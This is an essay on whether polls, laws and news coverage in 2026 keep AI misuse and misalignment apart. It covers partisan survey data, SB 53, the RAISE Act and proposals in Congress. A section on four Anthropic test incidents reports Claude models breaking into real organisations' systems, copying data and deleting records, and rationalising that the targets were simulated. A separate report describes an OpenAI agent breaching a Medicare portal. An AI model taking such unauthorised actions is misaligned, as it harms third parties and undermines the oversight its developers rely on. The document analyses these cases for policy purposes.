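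Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought so. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) presents this as relatively low polarization, because the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. But the 65-point gap on AI regulation is still very large. People's answers about AI become far more partisan when the question names politicians, as this gap is nearly three times the one on whether the government had done too little.

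### Which companies people like

Attitudes to AI companies have divided by party less uniformly. In 2024, 59 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence that AI companies in general would develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the figures were 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans.

Axios reports a similar shift in the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of well-known companies by reputation. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic had a gap of only 1 point and ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

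Anthropic had quarrelled publicly with the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If voters simply sided with or against the president, Anthropic's reputation should have divided them more than OpenAI's. Perhaps few had followed the dispute. In any case, these scores measure how much people like a company, and someone can like OpenAI and still expect its products to cause serious harm.

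### Four triggers of partisanship

Legislators of both parties worked together on AI in the early years, though not on every bill. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four cases of state AI regulation since 2019. In the survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67 percent of Democrats and only 38 percent of Republicans preferred formal regulation to looser oversight.

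From the survey and the cases, Jacobson and her co-authors identify four things that can set the parties against each other.

| Trigger | What happened in the states |
|---|---|
| Problem definition | An Idaho bill of 2019 covered software that predicts whether defendants are safe to release before trial. Legislators argued over racial bias, so its sponsor fell back on transparency, and the amended bill passed unanimously. |
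| Policy tool | Both parties in Illinois supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Some Republicans opposed a 2021 amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race. |
| Stakeholders | Ten insurance associations opposed or sought to weaken a 2021 Colorado bill on AI in insurance pricing, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. |
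| Policy area | A year later, some of that bill's vocal opponents in Colorado voted to regulate facial recognition, a subject less tied to the old dispute over discrimination in insurance. |

Supporters of a bill can therefore try to place it in a policy area where the parties are not already fighting. Jacobson and her co-authors call this "subsystem shopping" and expect it to become harder as AI becomes a policy area of its own, with organised lobbies and stricter proposals.

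The evidence for each trigger is thin, because several of them usually changed at once. Colorado's facial recognition bill had a different subject from the insurance bill, but six academics also testified for it and only two witnesses opposed it. Only about 2 percent of the invited legislators took the survey, and all the bills in the case studies became law, so the case studies leave out bills that partisanship killed.

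None of the four cases concerned criminals using AI or systems escaping control. But Jacobson and her co-authors argue that legislators cooperate more easily when a technology seems to create a new problem than when it seems to worsen an old one. An AI that acts against its developers' wishes is a very new political problem, and neither party had a traditional position on it. The gap between liberals and conservatives over human extinction suggests that this newness may not prevent partisan division for long, at least among voters.

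### Who gains and who loses

Politicians could also divide voters over AI by appealing to their beliefs about the economy. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would benefit from AI and who would suffer. They asked about prices, product quality and jobs, including whether AI would help workers or replace them. Using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, they found four groups.

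*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a range of expectations about AI. At the optimistic end, people expected AI to assist workers and bring consumers cheaper and better products, and they preferred policies that help people adapt, such as retraining. At the other end, people who felt threatened expected companies to replace workers and consumers to be worse off, and they preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses. These beliefs already correlated with political preferences, and the researchers think politicians could exploit that.

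This was one survey at one time, and the beliefs could be a result of people's politics as much as a cause. Respondents also distinguished between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, a distinction that has nothing to do with misuse or misalignment. An AI system that replaces a company's staff may be doing exactly what its developer and owner intended.

Politicians may not share their voters' beliefs about AI. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* reports parallel surveys of 1,100 local politicians and 5,510 constituents in Canada. The two groups differed systematically in how they expected AI to affect firms, consumers and workers.

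In other countries, parties have begun to divide over AI and work along familiar lines. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used a language model to classify speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the politicians' proposals for responding to AI's effects on work, 55.2 percent were about encouraging or investing in AI, 21.8 percent were about regulating or restricting it, and only 2.3 percent were about compensating people who lost out. Conservative, liberal and radical right parties mostly favoured adoption, the radical left mostly favoured restriction, and greens were evenly split.

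Governing parties were also more likely to describe AI as an opportunity, and opposition parties as a threat, even after Chueri and Törnberg allowed for ideology and country. American Democrats' growing worry since Trump returned to office fits this pattern, so some of it might fade if they won the presidency. But the parliamentary study covers what politicians say about jobs, and even in 2026 fewer than 1 percent of all speeches dealt with AI and work.

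### The 2026 midterms

Two rival networks of political committees spent money on AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, whose main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported candidates who wanted light national rules. Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, founded Public First, which supported candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to that network's political arm. Both networks backed Democrats and Republicans, so their spending did not give voters a simple party cue.

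Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems, became a prominent issue in several major races. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new ones in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent. It rose in both parties, from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. As with nuclear waste, people who disagree about national politics may agree about what they want built nearby. But voters would learn little about misuse or misalignment from a campaign about electricity bills and land.

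Many voters called AI important when pollsters asked about it directly. Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that 40 percent of registered voters in May called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent called it very urgent. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81 percent thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI. Neither question required a choice between AI and other issues, such as the cost of living. The answers show that few voters dismissed the subject, but they don't show that it changed many votes.

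Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51 percent of 1,001 registered voters thought Democrats would handle it better and 46 percent chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. AP-NORC's September poll also let people choose neither party, and 39 percent did, while 23 percent trusted Democrats more and 21 percent trusted Republicans more.

### Criminals using AI, or AI escaping control?

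Very few polls ask the same people about both dangers and report the answers by party. One that came close dates from June 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about 13 problems that AI might create, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and systems whose goals do not match human values. People ranked cyberattacks, but not mismatched values, among the four most important problems. According to Jacobson and her co-authors, Zhang and Dafoe found no significant link between party and how important people thought it was to manage AI. But in 2018 most Americans had never used a chatbot, and AI was not yet a campaign issue.

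More recent polls tend to ask about one danger, or to use wording that covers both. YouGov's question about the end of humanity does not specify how AI would cause it, so someone who fears terrorists using AI to design a virus would give the same answer as someone who fears an AI that nobody can switch off. AP-NORC's question about human control is closer to misalignment, but it asks what the government should prioritise, not how likely or serious the danger is. Conservatives were much less worried than liberals that AI would end humanity, yet Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to want AI kept under human control. The two polls may seem to disagree about party because people can want a precaution against a danger they think is unlikely.

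Americans distinguish between some effects of AI. Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life across its two surveys. Only 16 percent of people expected AI to have a negative effect on medical research, compared with 58 percent for jobs and 69 percent for privacy and data security. Answers varied more by area than by party. The partisan gap was 4 points on medical research and 9 on privacy. It was widest, at 21 points, on the environment, which had divided the parties long before AI did. There, 58 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expected harm.

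These areas separate harms by what they affect rather than by their cause. Privacy could suffer because a criminal uses AI to steal records, a company collects too much data, or an agent opens files nobody told it to open. An answer about privacy doesn't show which of these a person had in mind. The same is true of misinformation, which worried 84 percent of Americans when YouGov asked about the effects of technology in March 2026. People can use AI to spread false stories deliberately, but a chatbot can also give false information to a user who wanted the truth.

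Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, asked Americans in October 2025 how worried they were about 16 concerns. Political alignment had no significant effect on overall worry, although conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. That fits the pattern in the state legislatures, where racial bias was the subject most likely to divide the parties. The survey was run in the same month as the Wisconsin one, before the wide gaps of September 2026, so it cannot show whether party has since come to predict some of these concerns better than others.

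The Wisconsin survey tests more directly whether people have the idea behind the distinction. Eom and colleagues asked whether generative AI systems, which produce text or images, "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42 percent agreed, 33 percent disagreed and the rest took neither side. Anyone who believes this literally would find it hard to accept that misalignment is possible, because every harm would have to begin with an instruction. Yet only 15 percent agreed that AI "only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way", and 49 percent disagreed. Many people evidently know from experience that a chatbot can go wrong without being misused, even if they would not apply the same idea to an agent that breaks into a computer.

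Their views on responsibility are harder to reconcile. Sixty-five percent agreed that a generative AI system "should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions". Since 42 percent thought that these systems only follow orders, at least 7 percent must have agreed with both statements. Eom and colleagues do not break down the answers to any of these questions by party.

Polls outside the United States have also mostly measured general worry. *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows* (Jungco, 2025) describes a survey of 25 countries in which a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited about AI. The results show that Americans are unusually worried, but not what people in any country think could go wrong.

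There is some evidence that politics now predicts worry about an AI catastrophe, but no comparable recent figure for worry about criminals using AI. A better survey could describe two break-ins by an AI agent, one ordered by a criminal and one the agent carried out unprompted during routine work. It could then ask how worrying each case was and whether banning the user would prevent another. People who understood the difference should see more use in a ban in the first case, and comparing answers by party would show whether Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to recognize the difference.

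## Do laws, safety policies and incident reports keep misuse and misalignment apart?

Unlike polls, laws and safety policies have to name the dangers they cover. The EU's code of practice and the leading companies' policies mostly treat misuse and misalignment separately. State laws in California and New York list both as causes of a single "catastrophic risk". In December 2026 a draft bill in Congress took a new approach by making a developer's liability depend on whether its model's action was intended.

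### How the main texts divide the risks

| Text | Where misuse appears | Where misalignment appears | Separate thresholds or duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | "Malicious use" | "Malfunctions" | No duties, because it only reviews evidence |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Weapons, "cyber offence" and "harmful manipulation" | "Loss of control" | Separate risk levels, but one procedure |
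| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Misuse | Misalignment | Yes |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity | No threshold of its own | Shared thresholds, separate safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | "Catastrophic risk" | "Catastrophic risk" | Shared threshold, a few separate duties |
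| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | "Catastrophic risk" | "Catastrophic risk" | Much as in California |

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the report defines malicious use by someone's intention to cause harm, and malfunctions as cases where systems fail or operate outside their intended limits. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, notes that malfunctions include both unreliability and possible loss of control. The category therefore covers both a chatbot that gets a date wrong and an agent that resists being switched off, although the remedies have little in common.

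The EU's AI code of practice is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and following it helps them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists misalignment as one possible source. Its other headings describe kinds of harm rather than intentions, so the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks covers accidents as well as attacks. Its rules on reporting serious incidents make misuse and misalignment even harder to tell apart, because they set the same five-day deadline whether a thief copies a model's weights or the model copies them itself.

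Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to the specialists' distinction between misuse and misalignment. For misuse, it sets levels of ability at which a model could give serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation. For misalignment, it describes an exploratory approach based on signs that a model can reason well enough to undermine human control. A model that greatly speeds up AI research could raise both concerns, since a person might exploit it or it might act without direction. Anthropic's policy separates help with weapons from sabotage by AI systems that have extensive access and that people rely on heavily.

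OpenAI's framework instead sets thresholds for what a model can do, whoever directs it. A model needs the same skills to attack a power grid whether a person directs it or it is misaligned and acts unprompted, so one test of cyber skill can cover both cases. Once a model crosses a threshold, the framework has separate safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model. This is sensible because the distinction between misuse and misalignment matters much more for choosing safeguards than for measuring skills.

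Separate headings for misuse and misalignment help only if someone can test for each. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, warned that the most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Misalignment may be harder to test for than misuse. Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not revealed the misalignment it later found in its models.

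### "Catastrophic risk" in state law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model, one of the most advanced, will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

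1. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapons item mainly describes misuse, and evading control is close to misalignment. The cyberattack item covers both, because it depends on whether a human supervises the agent, not on intent. It covers an attack on a hospital network that a criminal orders and leaves an agent to carry out alone, and also one that an agent launches without any such order. It might not cover an attack in which the criminal directs every step, even though he wants the same result.

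SB 53 contains a few duties that apply only to misalignment. Large developers must explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will evade human oversight. They must also report, normally within 15 days, a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the thresholds for reportable incidents are high, and the break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably not have met any of them. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything.

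New York's legislature originally separated the two risks more clearly. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have required developers to report certain incidents that showed an increased risk of serious harm. Its list had separate entries for a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and for "unauthorized use" of a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments replaced the clearer wording because officials and companies wanted the two states' rules to match, not because voters had confused the two risks.

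SB 53 has also influenced proposals for federal law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk above the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or "the model evading its developer's controls". Combining these causes makes some sense for a power to block models, because a regulator who has to stop a model within days may not need to know whether a terrorist or the model itself would do the damage.

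### Three proposals in Congress

For some time, the federal government had been more interested in restraining state AI laws than in writing its own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says it actively opposed state regulation of frontier models because it feared overregulation. The first version of the FRONTIER Act still aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill called for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of "catastrophic risk", the same broad heading that California uses.

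By 4 December there were three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared.

| Proposal | Status | Main controls | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan's new version, without Obernolte's formal support | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced its introduction on 3 December | Government approval before release | Independent organisations |
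| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, published on 2 December | Government safety standards and power to block release | Government evaluators inside the companies |

All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. None had become law, and any that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Only the SAFE AI Act had formal support from both parties, with one Republican, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

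Most of the powers in these bills apply to dangerous models in general, but the SAFE AI Act also includes some that make sense only as remedies for loss of control. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to effectively ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would do very little to stop a criminal from using a model already on sale.

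### Whose intention would count?

The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. These are people or organizations outside the arrangement between the developer and the user, such as a company whose network an agent enters. Large sums of money would then depend on whether a harm was intended.

The rule's scope would depend largely on whose intention counted. In the price-list break-in, neither the developer nor the user wanted the agent to use a leaked password, so the supplier would have a strong claim. When a criminal directs a model to break into a company, the user intends the break-in but the developer does not. If only the developer's intention counted, the victim could sue the developer here too, and the rule would cover most misuse. If the user's intention were enough to exclude a case, developers would have a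 financial reason to call an incident misuse, and victims would have a reason to call it misalignment.

Victims would also struggle to prove their case, since the developer usually holds the best evidence. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A court would need the agent's logs, and perhaps the right to run the model again, to find out what the agent had been trying to do.

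Other proposals avoid this difficulty by making intention less important. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written a model state bill under which people who suffer catastrophic harm from a frontier model could get compensation without proving negligence, a defect or "absence of human control". Because they would not have to prove the last of these, the amount of human supervision, on which part of SB 53's definition depends, would be irrelevant to compensation. Porcaro wants courts to treat advanced AI as "ultrahazardous", a category in American law for activities such as blasting, in which those responsible pay for any damage, however careful they were. Trahan has also proposed a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

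Strict liability (liability without proof of fault) means that a victim need not reconstruct an AI system's reasoning, and it gives developers a reason to prevent harm from both misuse and misalignment. But a developer that pays the same for either still has to find out whether to close a customer's account or retrain the model.

### Four break-ins during tests

Anthropic's incidents show how hard that can be, even for a company with full access to its own models. All four happened during security exercises, built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models also lacked the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its public products.

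| Model | What it did | What it made of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository; 15 outside systems installed it | Wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Decided that the internet was a replica, then realised it was real and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company, copied user data and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
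| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Had tried to abandon the task and could not |

Anthropic found the first three of these incidents in July by searching 141,006 test runs. It found the fourth in August, and a wider search of about 481 million records then turned up nothing else as serious.

Anthropic changed its account from operational failure to misalignment largely because of tests in which it altered the evidence. It returned Mythos 5 to points in the original record and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs one at a time, without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The outputs therefore contained enough evidence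 to tell that the system was real, and Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted that evidence in whatever way let the task continue.

The case against the other models is less clear. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the company added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that it partly misunderstood its instructions. The internal model looked like a success at first because it stopped without prompting when it realised its target was real. But it usually continued in reruns, so Anthropic now thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

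The configuration error makes the incidents harder to judge. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet. The models were also following instructions to attack something. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar called the earlier OpenAI break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's case. An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* doubted whether the models were escaping on their own.

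The error explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they ignored signs of where they were. Two other findings suggest that the models' own dispositions mattered. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so the same error does not explain that incident. Neither finding is conclusive, because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, and the British test was a different exercise.

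Both explanations are useful because they lead to different repairs. Anthropic has tightened the isolation of its test systems, which would have prevented these four incidents whatever the models were like. It has also added training and new tests for biased reasoning, which isolation does not correct. It needs both, since one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four cases.

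### A Medicare portal and a rise in attacks

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

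The delay was a problem for the Australian government regardless of why the agent acted as it did. Officials cannot warn patients or secure a portal if nobody tells them about a breach, so a duty to report breaches promptly would be useful in cases of both misuse and misalignment. But a rule like SB 53 would probably not have helped, because a breach with minor effects is far below its thresholds.

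The attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described on 24 November were clearly misuse. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind.

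Checking customers and closing accounts can help with resold access, but not with an open model that an attacker runs on his own computer. The training that Anthropic introduced after its incidents would not be the obvious remedy for either problem.

Organisations under attack have less need to distinguish misuse from misalignment. The British agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, and McKerchar drew a similar lesson from the break-ins by AI companies' own models. Better security keeps out an agent whether or not a criminal sent it. This may be one reason cybersecurity specialists, who mostly work for the defenders, care less about misalignment than AI safety researchers do.

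### "Hack", "rogue" and "misuse"

Companies, politicians and journalists described these events very differently. In July Anthropic wrote that its models had "gained unauthorized access" to three organisations' systems, which describes the result without explaining it. TechSpot, a technology news site, wrote that the models "went rogue and hacked three organizations". CNN used "hacked" in an August headline about a Meta model that had entered another company's systems during a test.

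"Hack" is accurate in all these cases because it describes what happened to the victim. But it doesn't indicate the cause, and CyberScoop used the same word for attacks that people had ordered. Someone who read only the headlines would learn that AI was involved in a growing number of hacks, but not that some began with a criminal and others with a company's own test. Everyday speech usually merges misuse and misalignment in this way, by using one word for both.

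"Rogue" points to a cause, since it implies that an AI system acted against its developer's wishes, but it can also suggest more than the evidence supports. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) warned that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". "Collusive" does not fit Anthropic's incidents, because a single model worked alone in each. The headline "OpenAI's Medicare breach" puts the company's name where other headlines put the model's. Its readers would have little doubt about who was responsible, but would not learn that an agent had done it.

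Politicians sometimes distinguished misuse from misalignment even in short statements. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, a Democratic sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She used the popular word "hack" but made clear that the models belonged to the companies and that the trouble began in tests. This fits a bill that would make developers liable for unintended actions.

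The clearest confusion came in coverage of a Senate hearing. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties wanted to make the developers and users of advanced AI liable for its "misuse", to encourage companies to combat cyberattacks by "rogue AI agents". Specialists treat a rogue agent as the opposite of a misused one. The wording may be the reporter's rather than the senators'. Porcaro makes a similar connection in a more careful argument about liability. He lists break-ins by OpenAI's agents beside an attempt by state-sponsored hackers to use Claude against American government systems, and asks who should pay "when models go awry". Claude had not gone awry in the sense that OpenAI's agents had, because the hackers were using it for their own purposes.

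A few headlines and statements are not enough to establish how often people confuse misuse with misalignment. But descriptions differ most in cases where the cause emerged slowly. Anthropic needed two months and several kinds of experiment to decide that its models had been misaligned, and by then news reports had already called them rogue.

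## What do the earlier cases predict for misuse and misalignment?

AI will probably remain a political issue after the 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. In *Special Edition*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), already calls it the number-one issue of the 2028 presidential election, while admitting that nobody knows what form it will take. The earlier cases suggest what is likely, though not certain, to happen to the distinction between misuse and misalignment under four conditions.

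| Condition | Prediction | Sign that would support it | Sign that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents get heavy coverage under one label, such as "rogue AI" | People merge the two risks in public speech | Fewer reports and speeches about AI break-ins mention whether anyone ordered them | The share that mention it holds steady or rises |
| National leaders of each party warn about a different danger | Voters re-sort the risks by party | Republicans worry more than Democrats about one risk, and Democrats worry more about the other | One party worries more about both, or the parties barely differ |
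| Compensation depends on who intended the harm | Developers and victims move the line to suit their claims | A developer blames the user in court but the model in its technical reports | Its accounts match |
| A separate duty depends on the line | Experts and officials keep using it | They sort incidents by cause and respond differently to each kind | They stop sorting them although the duty remains |

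### One label for dangerous AI

Heavy media coverage tends to spread alarm about a hazard faster than it spreads the details that distinguish that hazard from others. Campaigners also have a reason to prefer a broad label, since it lets people with different complaints unite. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity but suggests that the idea may help fuel the movement against big technology companies. The climate campaigner McKibben (2026), in *It's Time for the Democrats to Run Against the AI Apocalypse*, links unease about AI with unease about global warming.

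Pollsters use broad labels too. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres, treated as one subject, were a major or crucial influence on their choice for Congress. Those voters could have been thinking of escaped agents, cybercrime or their electricity bills.

The term "GMO" is the obvious precedent for merging misuse and misalignment, since it covers crops with quite different risks. Vaccines are the main counterexample, because Republicans trust the polio vaccine far more than the COVID-19 vaccine. But each vaccine has its own name, and parents have to decide on each one. Most people have no everyday words to distinguish an AI break-in caused by misuse from one caused by misalignment, and they never have to choose between remedies.

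People may still separate the risks when someone describes both. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but that they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Human extinction and harm to others also differ in severity and likelihood, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of cause. Politicians can also distinguish the risks in a sentence or two. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan writes that people want to know who will be responsible if an agent "acts on its own and hurts them" and, separately, that the government will protect them from attacks by "bad actors".

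Headlines and slogans therefore seem likely to merge misuse and misalignment, but people may still understand the difference. To measure the merging, researchers would need to count how often reports from before 2026 mentioned who had ordered an attack, because specialists were complaining about confusion well before the election.

### Which party will oppose AI?

Published forecasts mostly concern attitudes to AI in general. In Axios' *Could robots make us even more polarized?* (2017), Dan Kahan reported slightly more concern about AI among conservatives but called the subject a "wild card". Hans Noel, a Georgetown political scientist, thought new issues usually either became partisan or failed to excite anyone. Both said it was hard to predict which side would take which view. They were right to be cautious, because Democrats had become the more worried party by September 2026.

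Later forecasters were more willing to predict which party would oppose AI. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expected Democrats to campaign against AI over jobs and the power of technology companies, and Republicans to defend it. He reasoned that a governing party gains little by attacking a development it presides over, and that Republicans had publicly allied themselves with technology executives. He also expected job losses to fall mainly on young, urban office workers, who tend to vote Democratic. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) supports this last point. It found that 62 of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, and attributed the pattern to the jobs people do there rather than to ideology.

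The economist Kling, in *Comments on Kyle Saunders*, doubts that AI will create a new political division. He expects hostility to AI to become another cause of the Democratic left, and predicts that anyone who praises AI at the party's 2028 convention "will be booed out of the hall". Republicans, he thinks, will listen politely to either side. The political scientist Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, agrees that existing divisions are absorbing the issue among voters. In figures he cites from the spring, 20 percent of Democrats viewed AI favourably and 56 percent unfavourably, while Republicans split at 33 percent each.

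Saunders sees a different pattern among donors, officials and policy staff, where AI divides each party internally. In *AIPolitics 18*, he places Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon among AI's critics, and some Democrats, including the investor Reid Hoffman, among its supporters. He thinks voters could divide in the same way if anger about data centres spreads, or if unemployment rises by about two points and people clearly blame AI. He says his theory was wrong if either happens and voters still do not sort by their views of AI within an election or two.

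Other forecasters thought populism could matter more than party. Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, described a contest between populism and institutions, and argued that Trump's alliance with technology companies had damaged his claim to represent populists. According to Fortune (2026), Rebecca Lissner, a former Biden adviser, thought either party could exploit a "populist AI backlash".

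Before the 2026 midterms, GZERO Media quoted Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who expected AI to be "background music" that year. His forecast was roughly right for Congress. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that less than 0.5 percent of respondents to a *New York Times*/Siena poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue. The forecast was wrong for many local contests, because voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

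These forecasts contain little about different kinds of risk. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, comes closest by naming both "autonomous models" and "models enabling bad actors", but it predicts the same outcome for both. It argues that if either party came to oppose safety measures completely, there would be little hope of preventing harm from either kind of model. It also cites gun control as some reassurance, because supporters of both parties still favour certain rules, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders.

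If the forecasters who expect absorption are right, Democrats will probably worry more about both misuse and misalignment, and the specialists' distinction between the two will matter little to voters.

### A different danger for each party

Voters could also keep two categories but attach each to a party. Republicans have long been concerned with crime, border security and competition with China, and these concerns make it natural to think of AI as a weapon in someone's hands. The Republican congressman Babin (2026), in *Trump sees the China threat*, describes a race against China that depends on smart policy, not government control. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that in September Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" People who see AI in these terms have more reason to fear an enemy's use of it than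 an American system that escapes control.

Misalignment would then suit Democrats, because it supports the case for restraining AI companies or slowing them down. But voters might come to use the word for a different hazard. Some of the campaign groups that opposed industry-backed candidates in 2026 believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. They would worry a great deal about an AI that followed its owner's instructions and made the owner too powerful, although specialists would not call that AI misaligned.

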